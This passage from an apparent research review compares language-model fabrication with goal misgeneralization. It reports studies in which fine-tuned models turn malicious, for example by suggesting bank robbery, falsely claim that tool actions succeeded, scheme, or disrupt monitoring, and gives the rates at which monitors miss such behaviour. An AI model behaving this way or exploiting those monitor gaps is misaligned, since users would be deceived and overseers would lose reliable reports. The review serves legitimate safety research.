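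Training on flawed data can nevertheless shift several traits at once. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues made a model more inclined to evil by fine-tuning it on maths problems with invalid solutions. Villegas-Suarez's team extended this experiment by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. They gave the model neutral questions and compared its activity with eight persona vectors. The more wrong the training answers were, the further the model's activity moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, even though none of the questions or answers were about those traits.

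### From wrong advice to bad aims

These shifts are part of emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. It may be one way that training on false statements leads to bad aims. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. The model behaved normally after training on correct answers, but after training on wrong ones it often gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. For example, when a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

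The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. This matters because a reward carries much less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that training activates a representation of a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining.

To look for that character, they compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening a single one raised the share of misaligned answers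 to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues' experiments also come close to the steering test for shared machinery, with mixed results. Strengthening the toxic feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate on factual questions. Strengthening a different feature, for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. In a separate preliminary study, however, the researchers asked about events after the model's training data ended, and strengthening the toxic feature led to more made-up answers, as did strengthening features for deception and for descriptions of crimes.

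The two results may be compatible, because they measure different things. A model can keep the facts it knows while becoming more likely to answer when it doesn't know the answer. If so, the second result is some evidence that one feature can affect both malice and fabrication. But a model acting as a villain may make things up as part of the role, and that would not explain much about why an ordinary assistant makes up someone's birthday.

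The same study shows that fabrication can increase without broad malice. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, it made up more answers about later events but gave no malicious replies in the main evaluation. A reasoning model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning did not make up more answers.

Wrong advice doesn't misalign every model either. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on wrong advice from Wang and colleagues' datasets and found almost no misalignment. Fine-tuning on replies written in the voice of an evil character produced much more misalignment. The wrong advice lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test, while the evil replies left them almost unchanged. Su and colleagues conclude that character matters more than incorrect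 content. They also trained models on a "hallucinatory" character, and these models fabricated confidently in subjects their training had not covered.

### Does the model believe what it learns to say?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues explain more specifically when false statements lead to misalignment. When they trained their model on the mildest wrong answers in mathematics, 4% of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% when they used the most extreme. None of the training answers contained anything harmful. After training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned a higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions.

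This suggested that misalignment comes from learning to say things the model represents as false. But answers that are more wrong also differ from milder ones in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment that kept the false claim the same. They chose 12 recent facts that the model already favoured over a false alternative, and taught it the false version in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. The researchers then removed the instructions and story, and fine-tuned the model on only the questions and answers.

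For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story produced less misalignment. A truth probe also indicated that the coherent story led the model to accept the false version more fully. Among the models trained on the first kind of answers, those that still represented the true version most strongly were the most misaligned (correlation 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another). The persona vectors did not predict the difference in misalignment, since both kinds of training data moved towards hallucination and dishonesty by similar amounts.

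If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, ordinary fabrication is a poor starting point for this route, because a model that invents a stranger's birthday has no stored date to contradict. The training that produced misalignment taught models to state things they had reason to reject, which is closer to lying. A model might still have an internal signal that it is guessing, but nobody seems to have tested whether training it to ignore that signal has a similar effect.

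Wang and colleagues' results don't fit this account perfectly. In their experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, although a model should find obvious errors easier to reject. Their grading may partly explain this. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent and did not count as misaligned.

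False statements aren't necessary for emergent misalignment. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters, which are neither true nor false. When they asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most also lost the ability to recognize their own writing, with accuracy falling to about chance. Tagade and colleagues therefore describe emergent misalignment as a breakdown of the assistant's usual character, and question whether the result is a coherent evil character.

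### Why emergent misalignment is a different failure

Emergent misalignment isn't goal misgeneralization, because in these experiments researchers deliberately trained models on wrong answers or rewarded models for giving them. A model that then gives bad advice about cars is doing what it learned to do. Persona vectors don't show goal misgeneralization either, because researchers bring out each trait by asking the model for it.

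The spread from cars to bank robbery is still a kind of misgeneralization, and it involves underdetermination because the training answers fit "give bad advice about cars" and "act like someone malicious" about equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens the malicious character because doing so makes the wrong answers more probable. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report another group's argument that models learn the broad solution because training finds it more easily than the narrow one. Langosco and colleagues expected models to learn proxy goals for the same reason.

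The evidence on emergent misalignment supports the view that hallucination and goal misgeneralization are similar in how training selects among solutions, but it doesn't show that the same component causes a model to fabricate and to pursue the wrong goal.

### Targets that cannot be reached

In some planning agents, a false prediction can become a goal. These agents contain a *generator*, a network that proposes future situations, called *targets*, for the agent to aim for. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) call a target hallucinated if the agent can't reach it from its current situation.

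They studied such targets in a grid game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. Some targets could never occur, such as a picture of the game with no agent in it. Others had become impossible. For example, the agent can't drop the sword, so once it has picked it up, it can never return to a situation without it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis based partly on this work, reports that about 3% of the generator's targets could never occur and 5% had become impossible.

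An agent can prefer an impossible target if it seems to shorten the route to a reward. Suppose defeating the monster is worth 1 point, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%. A real route of 20 steps is then worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the generator proposes an impossible situation that seems to cut the journey to 10 steps, the plan appears to be worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the agent pursues a target it can never reach. The agent then has a false belief, because its plan treats the situation as reachable, and a wrong goal, because it acts to bring that situation about.

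Some of these agents already estimate how hard each target is to reach, but they usually learn this only from situations they have actually reached. Training therefore contains no examples of impossible targets, and the estimates for them are extrapolations. Zhao and colleagues added a separate network, an *evaluator*, that learns the number of steps D from situation s to target g with the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

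where s′ is the situation one step later. D is zero if the agent has reached the target and infinite if the game ends without the agent reaching it. With repeated training, the estimate for an impossible target keeps growing, so a plan that depends on it loses its apparent value. The researchers trained the evaluator on the generator's own proposals and on situations from other attempts at the same level, so that it encountered impossible targets too.

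Agents with the evaluator pursued impossible targets less often and did better on levels they had not trained on. The evaluator mattered most for an agent that plans a whole chain of targets, since one impossible target ruins the plan. Without the evaluator, this agent failed so often on the full-sized grid that the thesis reports its results on a smaller one.

The thesis doesn't test its claim that fewer hallucinated targets mean less goal misgeneralization, and it acknowledges that the research did not start from that framework. The impossible targets are also only steps towards defeating the monster, which is still the right goal. If someone guaranteed the monster's defeat, the agent would have no reason to pursue those targets, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it never intended to reach them for their own sake. Its mistake is similar to the language model's, which moved the wrong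 way because its internal map of the grid was inaccurate. Correcting the agent's belief is enough to correct its target, whereas the maze agent sometimes goes to the corner even though its network represents where the cheese is.

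## Whether a remedy for one failure works on the other

If fabrication and goal misgeneralization have the same cause, a remedy that acts on that cause should reduce both. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives some reason to expect this, arguing that researchers can adapt methods for a particular kind of distribution shift to a matching safety problem, and vice versa. But researchers have nearly always tested a remedy only on the failure they designed it for, so most conclusions about whether remedies transfer have to come from how they work.

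### Penalizing wrong answers

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

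p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their rule gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better than abstaining. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. A random guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

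Some school exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the established tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test still rewards guessing. Stating the threshold also lets one model do best at every threshold, by guessing freely when t is 0 and abstaining often when t is 0.9. If the threshold is secret, a developer has to settle for one level of caution.

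Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under this rule, so the evidence that it would reduce fabrication is indirect. GPT-5-mini abstained far less when told that only right answers earned credit, so at least one model responds to stated scoring rules. In the multiple-choice experiments described earlier, abstaining on low-probability answers greatly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score when wrong answers lost points.

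A designer could apply the rule to an agent by giving 1 point for succeeding, 0 for asking for help, and a penalty for failing. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9. An ideal reasoner that gave the right-hand wall in CoinRun a 70% chance of being the goal, and could pursue only one goal, would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points by running to the wall, so it would ask for help instead.

The trained agent collects the coin in about 95% of its training levels, so always running right would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, which is better than always asking. Its failures in training are falls, collisions and delays, so the penalty might teach it to ask for help near a dangerous gap. But no training level would teach it to ask when the coin is in the middle. The penalty only helps a system that has some uncertainty to act on, and this agent has none about its goal. No one appears to have tried the rule on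 goal misgeneralization.

Kalai and colleagues' framework also leaves out mistakes about what a user wants. In their example, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. They don't count this as an error because the misunderstanding depends on something outside the prompt and the reply. A wrong goal is a similar mistake about what someone intended.

### Looking up what is missing

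A model that uses retrieval, searching documents before it answers, may find a fact that its training data lacked, such as a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced fabrication. They add that retrieval may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails.

When an agent has learned the wrong goal, the missing information is what its designers wanted. They could write this down, but that would help only if the agent could use it. The CoinRun agent takes only images as input. OpenVLA takes written instructions, but it still carried out tasks that those instructions prohibited.

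Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried something closer to retrieval for goals, with GPT-4 supplying the missing information. They paused the training of a maze agent two thirds of the way through, showed GPT-4 300 of its runs, and asked how it might fail in other mazes. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its usual location. They then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and asked GPT-4 which run was better in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these judgements, and it replaced the original reward for the rest of the agent's training.

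The researchers repeated this with different sizes for the region where the cheese could appear during training. The new reward improved the agent's performance on fully random mazes for seven sizes and made no difference for three. It helped most with a region of size 4 and did not help with a region of size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. The agent had finished its training in mazes of the original kind, so the reward model's penalty for going to the corner without the cheese probably never applied.

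A language model can use a retrieved page as soon as it reads it, but GPT-4's advice could help the maze agent only through further training that changed its weights. That training had to include some mazes where the advice made a difference. Nait El Barj and Sautory did not test whether similar feedback reduces fabrication.

### Asking for help

An agent that is unsure of its goal could ask someone who knows the goal. Trinh and colleagues found that asking for help always improved the CoinRun agent's results, even when it asked rarely. But when it decided whether to ask based on its move probabilities, it mostly asked too late, at the far wall.

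They therefore tried a *novelty detector*, a program that learns what training data look like and scores how far a new input departs from them. One version used the screen image and did barely better than the agent's move probabilities. Another used the agent's internal activity and did about as well as asking at random. Its requests came throughout the level, and the researchers found no connection between them and the appearance of the coin.

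Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which covered both CoinRun and the maze. Once the agent asked for help, an expert controlled it for the rest of the level. In CoinRun, two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its most probable move had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with the same small probability at every step. Novelty detectors and a method using several networks did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the expert.

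Asking the expert with a fixed probability at every step works because the chance of having asked grows with time. If the probability is 1% per step, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and a 95% chance after 300. An agent that picks up the coin by accident usually finishes before asking, while one that has run past the coin is still in the level and will probably ask eventually. In effect, the agent asks for help when it has gone a long time without success.

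The rule based on the most probable move had done poorly in the earlier study, where the expert supplied only one move at a time. At the far wall, one good move helps little if the agent then turns back to the wall. An expert who keeps control can go back for the coin, which probably explains the improvement.

Plaut points out that waiting is safe in CoinRun only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, an agent that waited a long time before asking would often ask too late. He suggests testing this by changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal.

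The problem also appears outside these games. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included grid worlds, video games and simulated robots. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy. The environments tested agents on unfamiliar tasks in general, not specifically on tasks where agents pursue the wrong goal, so the results are more informative about deciding when to ask for help than about goal misgeneralization.

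### Why a moved coin looks familiar

CoinRun's training levels already differ in their backgrounds, ground colours and monsters, all of which take up more of the screen than the coin. A detector that compares whole screens may therefore rate a moved coin as no more unusual than an ordinary change of scenery. The coin's position matters because it is connected to the reward, and a detector trained only on screens has no information about rewards. A detector that uses the agent's internal activity could also miss the change, because that activity may not represent the coin at all.

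Better timing of the expert's takeover is possible. Trinh and colleagues trained programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. With these programs, the agent and expert together collected more coins than the expert did alone. But the programs had seen the new coin positions during training, so they aren't a usable remedy and only show what better detection could achieve.

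Novelty detectors can miss false statements for a similar reason. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on seven kinds of bad behaviour withheld from the monitors' training data. One kind is a form of fabrication, in which the assistant pretends that a missing tool exists or that a failed action succeeded. For example, it tells a user that it has added "buy groceries" to a to-do list when the program returned an error.

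The researchers started with a *guard model*, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe conversations, and added two novelty measures. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a conversation's words are to a model trained on safe conversations. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from its usual range, allowing for normal variation. They set every monitor to flag only 1% of ordinary safe conversations. With a Gemma model of 9 billion weights, the monitors caught the following shares of bad conversations:

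| Unfamiliar behaviour | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Requests worded to defeat safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |

The published average rises from 39% to 46% with both measures. That average includes a set of familiar unsafe conversations. Without that set, the average rises from 31% to 39%.

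Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity misses the false claims about tools because a false claim that an action succeeded may differ from a true one in only a few words, whereas a flattering reply contains many unusual words. Averaging over the whole conversation hides those few words, much as the rest of the screen hides the coin. Yet the monitors also flag differences that don't matter. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%.

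This experiment comes closest to testing whether novelty detection transfers, and the same detectors did much better on scheming and sycophancy than on false claims about tools. But it does not test goal misgeneralization, because the scheming examples are conversations in which an assistant plans something harmful, and there is no evidence that a correct reward produced the plan. The experiment also measured whether a monitor detects bad behaviour, not whether a model behaves better.

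Feng and colleagues also tested whether training a guard model on some kinds of failure helps it catch others. A guard model trained on six kinds together detected the seventh better than separate guard models did when the seventh was scheming or hidden tool use. For most of the other kinds, joint training made little difference.

Nguyen and colleagues' abstention policy relies instead on internal signs that a language model can't answer. The CoinRun agent has no known equivalent of these signs.

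### What theory can guarantee

Mathematical results on asking for help make the required assumptions explicit. Plaut begins with an agent that must choose between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Without further information, the agent can only find out which is which by choosing, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

Plaut and co-authors proved that an agent can avoid such disasters if it can ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Over time, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking approaches zero. For example, if the number of requests equaled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would make 100 requests in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so the share of steps on which it asked would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

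The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation also applies in similar ones, and that the agent can calculate exactly how similar two situations are. Birthdays violate the first assumption, so the agent would have to ask about each new person. CoinRun violates the second in practice, because the available detectors treat a level with a moved coin as similar to the training levels.

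Liaw and Plaut proved a related result for an agent with no mentor. It can abstain for a reward of 0 or act and risk a large loss. The agent starts with familiar situations and gradually tries less familiar ones, on the assumption that rewards don't drop suddenly as familiarity decreases. This assumption may suit facts better, since a model's answers about people tend to become less reliable as the people become more obscure. The model could in principle learn how obscure someone can be before abstaining is better than answering. But it would need to find out whether its answers were right, and no one has applied the theorem to language models.

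### Permission to quit

A language-model agent that sends emails or changes files can do harm if it continues when it should stop. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), whose work Plaut describes, tested whether telling agents they could quit would make them safer. They used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a collection of tests for tool-using agents, and another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

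The study compared the standard prompt with two additions. The short addition only gave the agent the option to quit at any time. The longer one required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, needed more information about its task or situation, or lacked the knowledge to judge the risk. Averaged over 12 models, the short addition raised safety by 0.17 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.01, while the longer one raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. For the commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models, the average gain in safety was 0.64.

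The longer prompt covers both missing facts and uncertainty about the task, so it is one of the few remedies that could plausibly apply to both failures. But the scores don't show how often agents quit because they would otherwise have invented something, or how often they quit because they were unsure what the user wanted. Plaut also notes that the researchers used only one set of tasks and did not compare the prompt with one that urged safety without mentioning quitting. So some of the improvement may come from the reminder about safety.

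The prompt does not solve the CoinRun problem either, because an agent that has learned the wrong goal with no uncertainty about it may not quit.

### Searching for levels that expose the wrong goal

Training on varied levels greatly reduces goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but designers have to know what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find useful levels automatically. Their method uses *regret*, which for an agent π in a level θ is

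G(π; θ) = (best possible expected reward in θ) − (expected reward of π in θ)

One program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If a mouse goes to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, so the adversary keeps presenting such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. An adversary that looked for low rewards might choose mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Regret is zero there, because no agent could do better.

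Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training can fail to prevent goal misgeneralization if the levels that reveal it are rare. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 10,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.0001 points on average. If training only gets within 0.001 of the best possible average, it may well produce this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse encounters after training, and ignoring it loses more than 0.5 points each time, the mouse loses more than 0.45 points on average.

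They prove in their second theorem that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable falls short of the best possible expected reward by at most ε on any mixture of the available levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The agent's regret is therefore at most ε on every level, and so is its average regret over any mixture, including the one it meets in use.

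In experiments with computer-generated grid worlds, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but none matched the theory's ideal in every case.

The theorem assumes that the adversary can create the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. If the level generator can only put the coin at the right-hand end, as in the original CoinRun experiment, the adversary can't create a revealing level. Minimax regret therefore helps when revealing levels are rare in the training support, but not when they are outside it. For levels outside the support, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to Trinh and colleagues' work on asking for help.

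A counterpart for facts would search for questions that a model gets wrong and train the model on them. For birthdays, this would teach only one date at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a version of their theorem for agents that can't see everything about a level, but it allows for unavoidable regret, and nearly all the regret with birthdays is unavoidable. If a right answer earns 1 point and any other reply earns nothing, a model with no information about a person's birthday will have a regret of at least 364/365 in the worst case.

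The search might work better for teaching a model when to abstain. If wrong answers lose points, a model that guesses scores worse than one that says "I don't know". "Abstain when you don't know" is also a single rule that covers many questions, as "get the coin" covers many levels. An adversary could look for the questions where the model guesses most. No one appears to have tested minimax regret on fabrication in this way.

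### Two guesses about the reward

An older approach gives an agent the uncertainty about its goal that the CoinRun agent lacks. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a proprietary algorithm to find more than one reward that fits the training data. After training with the coin at the right-hand end, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these levels with the training data and produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

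The researchers then showed a person an image of each possibility and asked which was correct. The agent trained on the new kind of level using the chosen reward, still without any real rewards. In 50,000 test levels, it got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a program that always moved right. A version that pursued the average of the two rewards, without asking anyone, got it 65.4% of the time.

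The method, called *concept extrapolation*, needs examples of the new situation before the agent can adapt to it. Armstrong and colleagues describe the CoinRun problem as solved, but their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. They do not explain how the algorithm produces its two possibilities, so it is hard to judge whether it would find the right ones in a more complex game.

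A language model can also generate several possible answers and ask which is right. But one yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between two goals, and it settles what the agent should do in every level. Finding a birthday among 365 dates takes up to nine such answers from someone who already knows it, and they settle only that question. The version that averages two rewards has a closer counterpart, since a model that is unsure of the exact date could say "sometime in autumn" if its likely answers all fall then. Armstrong and colleagues did not test their method on factual questions.

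### Training a model to recognize itself

Tagade and colleagues measured how the same training affected both false answers and harmful aims, though the aims came from emergent misalignment. Because misaligned models had often lost the ability to recognize their own writing, the researchers tried restoring it. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 pairs of article summaries, teaching it to pick the one it had written over one by another model.

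They measured misalignment by averaging the results of four tests: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, a test with open questions, and two tests of whether the model would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes raised its average from 0.03 to 0.49. Self-recognition training then reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.08, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions, so the recovery did not depend on self-recognition.

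Self-recognition was also the least effective of the four at restoring truthfulness. It left an error rate of 0.25 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others. In a Qwen model, it was the weakest remedy overall.

Self-recognition training did better as a preventive measure. When the researchers applied each kind of training to GPT-4.1 before the harmful fine-tuning, only self-recognition reduced misalignment on all four tests. Training on correct financial or medical advice made the model less likely to disrupt monitoring but increased its errors on TruthfulQA, and training on general knowledge questions did the opposite. Across the three models they studied, self-recognition prevented misalignment most consistently, though not always most effectively.

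Training the models to pick a summary at random worsened misalignment in the two open models. This supports Tagade and colleagues' view that a stable sense of character protects against emergent misalignment. The result is weaker evidence about fabrication, because repeating a common misconception is different from inventing a stranger's birthday. The preventive experiments also show that a remedy can reduce harmful aims while making a model less truthful. Similarly, suppressing hallucination-associated neurons may make a model less compliant without making it more accurate.

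### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on fabrication | Effect on wrong goals | Transfer tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for wrong answers | Makes low-confidence guesses unprofitable; indirect evidence of benefit | Unlikely to help an agent with no doubt about its goal | No |
| Retrieval | Reduces it, but not when the search fails or the error is a miscalculation | No direct counterpart; feedback from GPT-4 helped in some mazes | No |
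| Asking for help and novelty detection | Monitors caught under 3% of false claims about missing or failed tools | Asking helps in CoinRun, but elaborate detectors do no better than chance | Partly, on scheming and sycophancy rather than misgeneralized goals |
| Quitting prompt | Not measured separately | Not measured separately; agents' overall safety rose by 0.40 out of 3 | No |
| Minimax regret | Unknown; might help teach abstention | Reduces the failure in grid worlds | No |
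| Concept extrapolation | Unknown | Raised coin collection from 59.1% to 71.7% | No |
| Self-recognition training | Mixed results on common misconceptions | Reduced emergent misalignment, a different failure | Partly, with related failures |
| Varied training levels | Cannot supply arbitrary facts | Greatly reduces the failure in CoinRun | No |
| Commit–abstain policy | Mainly reduces needless abstention | Unknown | No |
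| Suppressing hallucination-associated neurons | Slightly lowered accuracy in one replication | Unknown; may reduce over-compliance | Partly, on sycophancy and harmful requests |

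## What a single explanation predicts and how the predictions fare

Researchers have hardly ever tested the same remedy on both fabrication and goal misgeneralization, so they have to rely on other evidence to judge whether the two are the same phenomenon. Three rival accounts make different predictions about that evidence.

The *one-mechanism* account is that a single set of components makes a network proceed even when training hasn't settled the answer or the goal. Changing those components should change both failures. The *shared-pattern* account is that different parts of the network produce the two failures, but both arise from training in the same way, because several solutions fit the data and the learner's built-in biases favour one. More varied training data might then help with both, while changing one component would affect only one failure. Xu and colleagues' theory of hallucination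 and sycophancy is close to this view, since its equations don't depend on which components are involved. The *unrelated-failures* account is that the two share only a loose description, so any correlation between them should vanish once researchers control for a model's general ability.

| | One mechanism | Shared pattern | Unrelated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question or task | Both errors are about equally stable | Errors are stable if there is a pattern to extend, and vary if there is none | No particular relation |
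| Comparing models and training stages | The failures rise and fall together | They do so when training changes something they share | Only general ability links them |
| Improving a model's knowledge | Both change in the same direction | Missing facts become rarer, but goals can stay ambiguous | No particular relation |
| Probing for unfamiliar facts | The probe also detects ambiguous goals | It does not | It does not |

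### Repeating the question

DeepSeek-V3 gave a new birthday each time, while the CoinRun agent kept running to the wall. If that contrast held in general, it would count against a single mechanism. The usual way to measure it for language models is semantic entropy, which Hu and colleagues tried on their questions about scientists. A program sorts repeated answers, often ten, into groups, putting two together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

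SE = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) predicted which answers were wrong from semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Its average AUROC over 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.69, because it counts differences in phrasing as disagreement.

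"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" presents a method for detecting confabulations, which it defines as errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one attempt and "KRAS G12D" on the next. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors learned from false training text, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization, and it considers it unhelpful to call all of these hallucination. Goal misgeneralization would belong with the systematic failures, so under this classification semantic entropy detects the kind of fabrication that least resembles goal misgeneralization.

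The method still works fairly well on small models answering trivia questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.75 to 0.88 for four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. But many of the Qwen model's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost zero. A probe trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity could still distinguish some of these right answers from the wrong ones.

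Semantic entropy did much worse on a newer commercial model, GPT-5.4, scoring 0.48 to 0.62 across seven sets of questions in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026). Among questions that led to false answers, the share for which every attempt fell into one group ranged from 39% in a set of ambiguous questions to 99% in a set about invented financial reports.

The 99% probably overstates how consistent the answers were. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by text similarity, which can be very high even when two answers give different names or figures. On the financial questions, a graded measure of similarity scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4, while semantic entropy scored 0.49, so the answers did differ in some informative way. Each set also had only 30 to 200 questions.

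*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 further attempts all meant the same as the model's first answer. On four models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since answers that never vary have no entropy. Some fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look less certain than the errors.

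Their other results are more informative. Probes of the models' internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, so the difficulty isn't confined to methods that compare answers. And when Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Similarly, each of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents usually had a fixed preference, but agents trained with different seeds preferred different objects. However, the overlap between Qwen and Llama may be low simply because the Llama model, which is five times larger, answered many of the questions correctly.

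Some consistent errors occur even though the model knows the answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then asked them in equivalent ways that sometimes led to errors. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty. To check that the models knew the answers, they steered the models' activity towards correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the models knew, but under 8% of the errors on facts they didn't.

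A fabrication can also become more stable as a reply continues. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of false claims in long replies from four Qwen models and found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims in a run than for the first. For example, once a model has written that a stranger was born in Lisbon, it may describe a Lisbon childhood with little variation.

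Misgeneralized goals are less rigid than the CoinRun example suggests. Brown and Young's maze agents could choose differently when given the same two objects. Under the scoring model, an agent chooses the higher-scoring object 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

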